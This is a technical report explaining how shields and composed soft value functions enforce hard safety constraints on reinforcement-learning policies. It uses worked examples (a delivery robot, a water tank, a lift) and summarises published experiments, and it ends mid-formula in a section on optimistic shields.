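# Shields and composed soft value functions as ways to enforce hard constraints on learned policies

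## What a hard constraint is, and the two ways of enforcing it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much numerical reward as it can find. Reward is a good way to express how well a task went, but a poor way to express that a delivery drone must not fly into a building or that a robot must not fall down a stairwell. A hard constraint requires that such an outcome never happen, or that its probability stay under a set bound, no matter how much reward the policy could earn by violating the constraint.

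A penalty does not have this property. Suppose a robot loses one point for taking a shortcut and three points for taking the detour around it. The shortcut carries a 5% chance of a fall, and an engineer sets a penalty of 100 points for falling. The robot then loses 6 points on average by taking the shortcut, so it takes the detour. If the detour were longer and lost it ten points, the robot would take the shortcut despite the same penalty.

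In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) sort the work on safer reinforcement learning into methods that reshape the reward, methods that add a second cost function, and methods that block unsafe actions while the system runs. Shields belong to the third group. A shield sits outside the policy and uses a model of the environment to stop or replace dangerous actions. The alternative, composing soft value functions, comes from reward shaping. The designer adds a penalty for the forbidden outcome (an avoidance term) to the reward, computes a soft value function from that reward, and then uses a formula to combine it with the value functions of other tasks. The appeal of both methods is that engineers can work on avoidance separately, do it once, and keep the result when the task changes.

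The phrase "hard constraint" also has a looser use. When Anthropic presented the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, it used the phrase for high-stakes behaviours the models should never engage in. In this report, a hard constraint is always a condition on the probability of an outcome.

### Policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, and a reward for each transition. The transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over the actions available there.

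The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms weight the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from s when the policy takes action a first.

One small example will serve throughout. A robot makes three delivery legs. On each it chooses between a short way, which takes one step and carries a 5% chance of a fatal fall, and a long way, which takes three steps and carries none. Every step earns a reward of −1, including the step on which the robot falls, and a fall ends the run. There is no discounting, and the robot cannot wait or turn back. The chance of surviving k short legs is 0.95 to the power k, which gives four combinations:

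| Legs walked the short way | Steps in a completed run | Chance of a fall over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 1 | 7 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 9.75% |
| 3 | 3 | 14.26% |

A robot that maximizes reward alone takes the short way every time. Its expected return is about −2.85, slightly better than the −3 of a completed run, because a fall wrecks the robot and so raises the return slightly by ending the step penalties.

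Trained systems can also do well without staying safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a tool that builds shields automatically, includes a test in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. An agent without a shield converged to a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

### Soft values and temperature

An ordinary optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q and ignores the rest. A soft value function comes from a different objective, the expected return plus a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The bonus is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) multiplied by a number τ, the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, give the resulting optimal policy, the softmax of the soft Q-function:

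π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

At the start of its last leg, the robot can go the short way, with Q = −1, or the long way, with Q = −3, and we treat each way as a single choice. At τ = 1 the short way is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the long one, so the robot takes it 88% of the time. It takes the short way 98% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 60% at τ = 5. The soft value of the state at τ = 1 is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ −0.87, which is higher than the −1 of the best single action because the bonus for randomness is larger than the expected loss from sometimes going the long way.

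A common variant penalises the policy for departing from a default behaviour, the reference policy. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) notes that with a uniformly random reference policy, this penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus, up to an additive constant, and that a different reference policy can include prior knowledge, for instance from an expert's demonstrations.

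The softmax formula gives every action with a finite Q a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero. This is harmless when the worst action wastes two steps, but it matters more when the worst action is forbidden, because the policy can still take it.

### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

The strictest requirement, called an absolute constraint, is that the probability of the forbidden outcome be exactly zero. In the delivery example, only the nine-step plan meets it. Könighofer and colleagues doubt that it is realistic everywhere. A drone that shares the sky with other aircraft may be unable to rule out a collision if they behave erratically enough.

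A risk bound is looser. It requires that the probability of the forbidden outcome over a whole run be at most some number δ. With δ = 10%, the robot may take two short legs and must walk the third the long way. The bound covers the whole run because a limit of 5% on each leg would permit three short legs, with a total risk of 14.26%. The run also needs a stated length, because small risks accumulate. At 5% per leg, a robot that always takes the short way is more likely than not to have fallen by its fourteenth leg. Könighofer and colleagues point out that when a shield bounds risk over an infinite horizon, a persistent small risk becomes a near certainty, so the bound is almost as conservative as an absolute constraint. They say designers therefore often fix a finite horizon, such as the mission time or battery life.

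Most of the well-known algorithms enforce a limit on expected cost rather than a hard constraint. The designer defines a cost for each state and action and requires the expected sum of these costs, usually discounted, to stay below a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this form to its mathematics. The expected cost has the same structure as a value function, so one can add it to the reward with a multiplier and use standard methods. A bound on the probability that something bad happens at any point in a run is much harder to optimise directly, and most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

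A plan can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other, even in the delivery example. Suppose a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0, and costs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the robot takes the long way twice and the short way last, any fall happens on the seventh step, where its discounted cost is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The expected discounted cost is then 0.05 × 0.53 ≈ 0.027, which satisfies a cost limit of 0.03. Discounting doesn't change the probability of a fall, which is still 5% and exceeds a risk bound of 3%.

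Even without discounting, the cost limit can differ from the probability of a violation. If costs range from 0 to 1, and the designer assigns 1 to injuring a bystander and 0.5 to wrecking the robot, then a limit of 0.03 allows a 6% chance of a wreck.

Limiting expected damage also differs from limiting damage in every run when the budget is more than one unit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single state. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the run. The best policy whose expected damage is at most c goes left with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5, this probability is 5/6, so about a third of runs end with more than five units of damage, and about one in forty end with twenty or more. The best policy that keeps damage at or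 below five with probability one goes left exactly five times and then goes right.

That second agent must track how much damage it has already done. Castellano and colleagues prove that policies based only on the present state are not enough for constraints of this type, but become sufficient when the remaining budget is added to the state. Their result also extends forbidden outcomes to include a running total that passes a limit, as well as a place the robot must not enter.

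An expected-cost limit does bound risk in one case, when each visit to a forbidden state counts as 1, visits are not discounted, and the expected count must stay below δ. The chance of at least one visit can never exceed the expected number of visits, so the risk is also below δ; Wachi and colleagues give the short proof. But this limit can be stricter than the risk bound requires. If a robot that slips into a forbidden zone spends four steps there on average, a 5% chance of slipping gives an expected count of 0.2, so a limit of 0.1 would exclude a policy that a 10% risk bound allows. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) describe the same relation for robot collisions in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A suitably chosen cost can imply the probability bound, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Their method constrains the probability directly, using a constraint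 function that indicates whether the whole trajectory stayed in the safe set.

A system that "satisfies its safety constraint" may not satisfy a hard constraint in the sense used here. A limit on expected cost counts as a hard constraint only when the designer has chosen the cost so that the limit implies a bound on the probability of a violation.

### Viable states

A state can be harmless even though harm has become unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything detectably abnormal happens. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the edge is still undamaged and on the road, but it can no longer stop in time.

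A state is viable if some policy can avoid the forbidden outcome forever from there. Massiani and colleagues call the set of viable states the viability kernel, and their definition requires avoidance at all times with probability one. In a deterministic world, every policy eventually fails from a state outside the kernel. If outcomes are random, a policy may avoid failure by luck, but none can guarantee it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone in a southwest wind, in a cell next to a building. If it flies east, it hits a building. If it flies north, it may get through, or a gust may push it into the wall. Since no policy can rule out a collision, the cell is as bad as a crash under an absolute constraint.

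Under a risk bound, viability becomes a matter of degree. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimal value of a state, which is the smallest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there. A state is viable if this probability is zero.

In the delivery example, every state before a fall is viable because the long way is always open. If the long way is closed on the third leg, even the starting state is no longer viable, because every route must take the short way on that leg and the minimal probability of a fall is 5%. No policy can then satisfy an absolute constraint, but a policy can still meet a bound of 10%, even if it takes the short way on one other leg.

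Checking only whether the next action leads straight into a forbidden state therefore protects very little, and a useful method must also account for later steps. A shield does this by analysing its model in advance, while a value function includes the penalty for a later violation in the values of earlier states.

### The two methods, and why people want them

Alshiekh and colleagues brought the shield into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from; a post-shield lets the policy choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Under an absolute constraint, a shield for the delivery robot would block the short way on every leg. Shields are appealing because their guarantee concerns the actions that reach the environment, so the policy's inner workings do not matter.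 The same shield works for a neural network, a hand-written rule or an agent that has just started training. A shield also does not need a full model of the environment, only a safety model, which covers the part of the dynamics that affects whether the forbidden outcome occurs. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a drone's shield can ignore the air temperature and the delivery address. A good shield is also permissive, meaning that it leaves safe behaviour alone, and the most permissive kind never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

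Composition has a different purpose, which is to avoid training a new policy for every task. Training takes a lot of time and computation, and ten possible goals give 1,024 sets of goals that someone might want a robot to pursue. If the robot has already learned to reach the post room and, separately, the workshop, composition uses a formula to produce a policy for reaching either one, with no further training. van Niekerk and colleagues, building on work by Emanuel Todorov from 2009, divide each task's soft Q-value by the temperature and exponentiate it to get a quantity called desirability. They take a weighted average of the desirabilities and convert the result back with a logarithm. If an action is worth −2 for the post room and −5 for the workshop, then equal weights at τ = 1 make it worth about −2.64 for the combined task. As the temperature falls, this value approaches −2, the better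 of the two. In a video game, their agent combined skills it had learned from raw pixels and solved new tasks immediately. The hope for safety is that an agent could learn avoidance once, as another skill, and then combine it with every new task.

### What decides between them

A shield can aim to keep the probability of the forbidden outcome at zero or below a bound, and can do so while the policy is still learning. The theorem behind composition shows only that the combined value function is optimal for the combined reward. Whether an optimal policy for that reward also avoids the forbidden outcome depends on the avoidance term, and Massiani and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly. An agent that learns the penalty by trial and error also has to run into the forbidden outcome, at least in simulation, before it can learn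 to avoid it.

Each guarantee rests on assumptions. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is relative to its model. If the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. If the long way in the delivery example carried a 1% risk per leg, the "absolutely safe" nine-step plan would fail in about 3% of runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the model is estimated from data, statistical errors in the probabilities also compromise the guarantee. The exact composition result of van Niekerk and colleagues assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the tasks differ only in the rewards at their end states. A short way with a 5% chance of a fall violates the first assumption. How much is lost in such cases is an open question. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization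 of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, study a related scheme without temperatures. In deterministic environments, they can build the value function for any set of goals from two learned ones. With random transitions, their counterexample shows that each set of goals may need its own optimal policy, so the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

An absolute constraint makes the delivery robot walk nine steps where three would do, and Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with probability one usually lower the reward a policy can earn. Shields also require building and analysing a model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. Combining skills takes little work, but the skills have to be trained first, and an error in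 an avoidance skill carries over to every task built from it.

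## Shields that rule out a forbidden outcome entirely

In 2015 Roderick Bloem and co-authors proposed attaching a shield to a reactive system, such as a controller that answers requests, to enforce safety properties while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues designed a version for learned policies that enforces absolute constraints. An algorithm builds a game from a description of the rule the policy must obey and a description of how the environment can behave. It solves the game before learning starts and stores the solution as a table of allowed actions.

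### The rule, the safety model and the game

Their running example is a hot-water tank. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. A learning program operates the valve and tries to save energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so the program has to learn this.

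The rule must be a safety specification. This means that whenever a run breaks the rule, some finite beginning of the run already contains the violation, and nothing later can repair it. "The tank never overflows" qualifies. "The robot eventually arrives" does not, because a robot that is still on its way may yet arrive. Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The wear rule for closing the valve is then

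G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. A known procedure translates formulas like this into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one step at a time and enters an error state when the run breaks the rule. Besides the error state, the tank's automaton has six states, which record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. Without this record, the automaton could not distinguish a permitted closing from a forbidden one that comes a second after the valve opened.

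The second description, the safety model, is also an automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues call it an abstraction. It divides the water level into a hundred one-litre bands and records which bands can follow which under each valve setting, but it omits energy. It must accept every run the real tank can produce and may also accept runs the tank cannot, so a coarse model with finitely many states can stand in for an environment with infinitely many.

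The algorithm then pairs every state of the first automaton with every state of the second. For the tank, this gives 600 combinations, plus two special states, one for errors and one explained below, for a total of 602. The controller plays a game against the environment on this product. At each turn, the environment produces any observation the safety model permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the run never reaches the error state. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same step for a Markov decision process, where they delete the probabilities and let an opponent choose among the possible outcomes. They note that this also helps when there is too little data to estimate the probabilities.

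The other special state covers observations that the safety model had excluded. The construction treats this state as winning, because the controller only has to play correctly in environments that fit the model. The shield therefore stops restricting the policy once the model proves wrong, and a deployed system would need another fallback for that case.

The finished shield stops the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in during that time while nothing flows out. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can drain out in that time.

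### Removing the doomed states by hand

The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the set of states in which the run has already broken the rule. It adds every state from which each available action could lead into the set, and repeats until there are no more states to add. The states left over are the viable ones, which game theorists call the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

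Suppose a robot carries letters from a depot to a post room through a corridor. A shortcut from the corridor passes the top of a wet ramp that ends in a stairwell.

| State | Actions and possible next states | Round of removal | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | wait → depot; leave → corridor | never | wait, leave |
| Corridor | back → depot; detour → post room; shortcut → post room or upper ramp | never | back, detour |
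| Post room | wait → post room; return → corridor | never | wait, return |
| Upper ramp | brake → upper or lower ramp; climb → corridor or lower ramp | 2 | none |
| Lower ramp | brake → lower ramp or stairwell; climb → upper ramp or stairwell | 1 | none |
| Stairwell | none, the robot has fallen | start | none |

The set begins with only the stairwell. In the first round, the algorithm adds the lower ramp, since both braking and climbing there can end in a fall. It leaves out the upper ramp because no action there leads directly to the stairwell. In the second round, it adds the upper ramp because both actions there can lead to the lower ramp, which is now in the set. In the third round, it leaves out the corridor because only the shortcut can lead to the upper ramp; going back and taking the detour cannot. The depot and the post room also stay out, so the algorithm stops.

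The shield allows an action only if all its possible next states are viable. It therefore blocks the shortcut, even though a robot that skids onto the upper ramp is still undamaged and may well climb back. A check limited to the next step would allow the shortcut and would not detect danger until the robot was on the lower ramp, where every action can end in a fall.

### Before or after the policy chooses

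A pre-shield acts before the policy chooses and a post-shield afterwards; Alshiekh and colleagues call them preemptive and post-posed. The list that a pre-shield gives the policy is

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where g is the current state of the game, l the latest observation, δ the function that gives the next state of the game, and W the winning region. A post-shield checks the policy's choice against the same set and takes any substitute from it.

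Under an absolute constraint, pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable. Heck and colleagues convert a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A pre-shield converts into a post-shield that allows the listed choices and replaces the rest. If the policy is randomised, Heck and colleagues remove the blocked actions and rescale the remaining probabilities. For example, if a policy takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the shield blocks the first, the other two probabilities become 60% and 40%. The soft policy that took the short way on the last delivery leg 88% of the time always takes the long way once the shield blocks the short one.

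The practical differences matter more during training. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, which is a list of the available actions. Könighofer and colleagues name proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning as two common algorithms that have versions with masking. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. But it can slow exploration, and when it replaces the policy's proposed action, the designer must decide which of the two actions to credit.

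Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the learner to treat a proposed action that the shield replaces. It can punish the proposed action or give it the reward that the substitute earned. With the second method, unsafe proposals can become part of an optimal policy, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay on after training with either method. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action.

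Designers can also choose which action the shield substitutes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists a fixed action such as braking, the action with the least risk, and the safe action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues have the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Their argument that learning still converges requires the substitution rule to stay fixed over time, so that the shield and environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process. The learner must also observe the shield's internal state when that state matters, as it does for the three-second rule.

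### Why a local rule gives both guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of shields, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that every policy, however poorly trained, satisfies the rule while the shield is on. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation. Heck and colleagues restate these properties for Markov decision processes as strong safety and strong permissiveness. A shield with strong safety makes every policy safe, and one with strong permissiveness leaves every safe policy unchanged.

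The first proof starts from the fact that every viable state has at least one allowed action, since the algorithm would otherwise have removed it. Allowed actions lead only to viable states, so a run that starts in a viable state always stays in viable states, whichever allowed actions the policy picks.

For the second property, suppose a policy sometimes chooses a blocked action. It then has a positive probability of reaching the state where that action is blocked, choosing the action, and landing in a doomed state. Every policy has a positive probability of a violation from a doomed state. The policy's overall probability of a violation is therefore positive, so it was never safe.

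Both arguments depend only on the present state and the actions available there, not on how the run got there or what the policy would have done had chance turned out differently. This works because the tolerated probability is zero. A policy meets an absolute constraint only if every possible branch of its future carries zero risk, so the shield can judge each branch separately. When the tolerated risk is above zero, the risk allowed on one branch depends on the risk on the others, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then provide both guarantees in every environment.

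Minimal interference depends on the safety model. Alshiekh and colleagues show that for every blocked action, some environment consistent with the model and the run so far would make that action dangerous, but the real environment may be safer. If the tank's pump delivers at most 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, since the level could rise only to 98.5. The shield would still block it because the model allows for 2 litres per second.

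### Only the possible transitions matter

For the letter robot, the algorithm used only the support of each action, which is the set of next states with nonzero probability, and not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the shortcut ends on the ramp once in a thousand times, and every action on the ramp slips downwards once in a hundred. A robot that takes the shortcut once, and climbs whenever it is on the ramp, then falls with a probability of about one in ten million. The shield still blocks the shortcut, just as it would if the robot skidded half the time.

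Removing a transition has a different effect from making it rare. If an engineer fits brakes that never slip on the upper ramp, the robot can stand there forever. The upper ramp is then viable, so the shield allows the shortcut.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that, if the rule only demands avoidance, a shield computed from a safety model is also a shield for the real environment, provided that the model contains every transition that can really occur. Extra transitions may make the shield stricter but not unsafe. If the rule also demands that the agent reach a goal with probability one, their theorem requires the model to contain exactly the real transitions, because a nonexistent transition could otherwise be mistaken for a route to the goal.

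With the new brakes, a robot that skids onto the upper ramp is safe but stuck, because the shield blocks climbing, which can still send the robot to the lower ramp. The second kind of rule, which also takes the goal into account, would treat the upper ramp as a dead end and block the shortcut again. It still cannot make the robot deliver anything. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent will reach the goal if it is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. They give no upper limit on how long this takes.

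### What the proofs assume

The first premise is that the safety model covers everything the environment can do. If the real tank can gain 3 litres in a second and the model rules this out, the proof of correctness does not apply.

The second is that the shield can observe the current state. When it cannot, Carr and colleagues replace the state with the set of states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield can update this set using only the graph of possible transitions. It allows an action only if, for every set that could result, some policy can still satisfy the rule. Uncertainty about the state makes the shield more cautious. The car from the earlier example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second on a dry road. If ice cuts its braking to 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres. A shield that cannot distinguish ice from a dry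 road has to start braking 100 metres from the cliff on either surface.

Tracking the set of possible states takes a lot of computation, since even a moderate number of states has an enormous number of subsets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit the size of these sets. In the experiments of Carr and colleagues, agents that were given the set of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices, because the set describes where they might be and not what their actions could lead to.

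The third premise is that the run starts in a viable state. If the long way is closed on the third delivery leg, the algorithm removes every state, including the start, and the table contains no allowed actions. In such states, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back on the actions with the lowest risk. The delivery robot would then take the short way only on the third leg. This is the safest plan available, but it no longer satisfies an absolute constraint. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement where possible, or defining an emergency action such as braking or landing.

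### The price of zero risk

When all three long ways are open, the algorithm finishes almost at once. It starts with the fallen state and finds no other state to add, because every leg has an action that cannot lead to a fall. The shield therefore leaves only the nine-step plan, with an expected return of −9 instead of about −2.85. It would leave the same plan even if the short way carried a one-in-a-billion risk of a fall.

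Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone delivery with a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone off course. Under a shield that allowed no risk, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building and ended with a lower reward than under shields that allowed a little risk.

Heck and colleagues measured what share of an agent's choices the classical shield allows. For agents trained on reward alone, the share was 2% in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, 16% in the larger of two drone tasks, and 77% in a battery management task. Training an agent to prefer safe choices raised the share to 99% in the drone task and 98% in the battery task, but it stayed at 2% in the corridor. A zero-risk shield can therefore block almost none of an agent's choices or almost all of them, and training the agent to be cautious does not always reduce how many it blocks.

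A shield can even improve performance when taking a safe route sacrifices little reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a grid world in which the agent must avoid an adversary that patrols a fixed route. With a zero-tolerance shield, the agent quickly learned to reach its goal because the shield handled evasion, the hardest part of the task. Without one, the agent never learned to evade the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

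### The 2018 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their post-shield on small simulated tasks and computed every shield in seconds on a desktop computer.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions in order, 9×9 grid | Collisions | Under 2 seconds | Only learners without a shield had negative rewards |
| The same with a moving obstacle, 15×9 grid | Collisions | Under 2 seconds | Only one shielded variant found the best path |
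| Car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded car never did |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching too soon | Under 1 second | All learners found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Pac-Man-like maze, 18×5 grid | Collisions with a ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

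The grid robots learned with a table of Q-values, while the car used a neural network with three hidden layers. The car moved 3 pixels per step, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, and had eight sensors that triggered within 60 pixels of a wall. On the 15×9 grid, the successful variant let the learner submit three ranked actions and did not punish it when the shield corrected them. Variants that submitted only one action, or that punished corrections, settled on a longer path. The details of a post-shield can therefore affect what the policy learns even when safety is guaranteed.

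The safety results mostly confirm the proof. In the grid worlds the shield had an exact model, so a collision would have indicated a programming error. The faster learning is a separate finding with thinner evidence, consisting of one plot of reward per episode for each task, over 100 to 1,000 episodes. The speedup also did not appear in every task. The 2017 preprint by Alshiekh and colleagues includes the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent obeyed both rules, and its learning performance was the same as without the shield.

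## Shields that keep the risk under a set bound

A zero-risk shield is no use where every action carries some risk. Suppose the long way in the delivery example had a 0.1% chance of a fall on each leg. The nine-step plan would then end in a fall in about 0.3% of runs. Many operators would accept that, but a zero-risk shield would block every action because each could lead to a fall. Könighofer and colleagues give the practical case of sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but can fail catastrophically. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one that treats failure as the normal case is too pessimistic to give useful results.

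The obvious remedy is to replace the absolute constraint with a risk bound δ. This is hard because a shield checks one action at a time, while the bound covers the whole run, including random outcomes that could have occurred but did not.

### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. For every action a in state s, they compute r(s, a), the probability of the forbidden outcome if the policy takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. The smallest of these numbers in a state is r*(s). The shield allows an action if

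κ · r(s, a) ≤ r*(s)

where κ is a setting between 0 and 1. (The paper writes δ for this setting, but here δ is the risk bound.) At κ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at κ = 0 it blocks nothing. At κ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would leave the policy with nothing to do. An operator can change κ during a run, and Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening it temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

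A ratio works badly when the safest action has no risk. In the delivery example, the long way has zero risk, so the short way fails the test for every κ above zero, and the shield is as strict as an absolute one. Where some risk is unavoidable, the same rule can be too lax. Heck and colleagues describe an agent that faces two optional 10% risks in a row and then an unavoidable one. The safest policy fails 10% of the time. Taking the first optional risk raises this to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with κ = 0.5 allows it. The shield allows the second optional risk by the same calculation, and an agent that takes both fails 27.1% of the time.

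Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead of a ratio. Their shield allows an action if the probability of the forbidden outcome within a set number of steps is at most the threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. With a threshold of 5%, the delivery robot may take the short way on the first leg, since it could then take the long way twice and keep its total risk at 5%. The calculation gives the same answer on the second and third legs because it leaves out the risk the robot has already taken. The robot therefore takes three short legs and falls in 14.26% of runs, although the bound was 10%. Raising the threshold to 10% changes nothing, and lowering it below 5% blocks the short way on every leg, so no threshold gives two short legs and a long one.

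Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, an agent can take a 10% risk at each of four steps, but the bound for the whole run is also 10%, so a safe policy may take the risk only once. A shield could always allow the risky action, since the agent can still behave safely afterwards. It could also allow the action only once, or forbid it. They choose to always allow it, even though an agent that takes the risk every time fails in 34% of runs. In their view, shields that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. Forbidding the action would work in this example, but in other cases the same rule can block every action even though safe policies exist.

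Jansen and colleagues had considered a stricter test, which allows an action only if the risk stays under the bound however badly the policy behaves later. With a 10% bound, this works for the delivery robot. The shield makes it walk the first leg the long way, after which even two short legs carry a risk of only 9.75%. With a 5% bound, the test is too strict. The shield blocks both ways on the first leg because two short legs could follow even a long one, for a risk of 9.75%, although the nine-step plan carries no risk.

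Their experiments show that threshold shields clearly reduce accidents, although an operator who needs a guaranteed risk bound cannot rely on them. They used a simplified *Pac-Man*, in which a game ends when the player has collected every dot or a ghost catches it, and a shield that looked ten steps ahead. On the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during 300 training episodes from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts the agent won almost no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead did not stop the ghosts from encircling it. Its average score still rose from −129 to 340, since it survived longer and collected more dots. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%. In Könighofer and colleagues'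 windy drone task, agents with thresholds of 3% and 5% also learned faster and collected more reward than agents with no shield.

### Why no shield can give both guarantees

A zero-risk shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Jansen and colleagues remarked in their 2020 version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, that probabilistic guarantees have no notion of a maximally permissive policy. Heck and colleagues turned this into a theorem by proving that, for every risk bound strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state environment has no shield with both properties.

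A robot in a lift illustrates their proof. The lift takes the robot to the east or west floor with equal probability. On each floor, one door leads to the post room and the other to an open stairwell, where the robot falls. The five states are the lift, the two floors, the post room and the stairwell. The bound on the risk of falling is 50%.

| Policy | Door on the east floor | Door on the west floor | Chance of a fall |
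|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stairwell | Post room | 50% |
| B | Post room | Stairwell | 50% |
| C | Stairwell | Stairwell | 100% |

Suppose a shield had both properties. Policies A and B are both safe, so the shield must allow the stairwell door on the east floor under A and on the west floor under B. If the lift goes east, policy C has the same history as A and proposes the same action. The shield therefore receives the same inputs and must let the robot through. If the lift goes west, the same is true of C and B. The robot falls every time under C, so the shield is not safe.

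The same argument works for other bounds if we change the lift's probabilities. For a bound of 10%, suppose the lift drops the robot into the stairwell 5% of the time, takes it to each floor 5% of the time, and takes it to the post room the other 85%. The robot then falls in 10% of runs under policies A and B, and in 15% under C. For a general bound δ, let x be half the smaller of δ and 1 − δ. The lift leads to the stairwell with probability δ − x, to each floor with probability x, and to the post room with probability 1 − δ − x. A and B then meet the bound exactly, and C exceeds it by x. The argument fails at δ = 0 because A and B are no longer safe.

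A and C both take the stairwell door on the east floor, but only A is safe, because of what it would have done on the west floor. A run that goes east contains no evidence about behavior on the west floor, and neither a faster computer nor a more accurate model would supply that missing information.

The conflict does not arise in every environment. If the delivery robot never randomises, a shield that counts the short legs the robot takes and blocks the third makes every policy safe under a 10% bound, without changing any policy that was already safe. The only random event is whether the robot falls, and a fallen robot makes no more choices, so the shield only has to consider the branch where the robot has not fallen.

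### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield cannot have both properties in general, Heck and colleagues design shields that keep one of them and a weaker form of the other. Their optimistic shield treats the policy as if it behaved as safely as possible on every branch outside the current run. It keeps a running total of the avoidable risk that the policy has taken, and each step k adds

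Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ))

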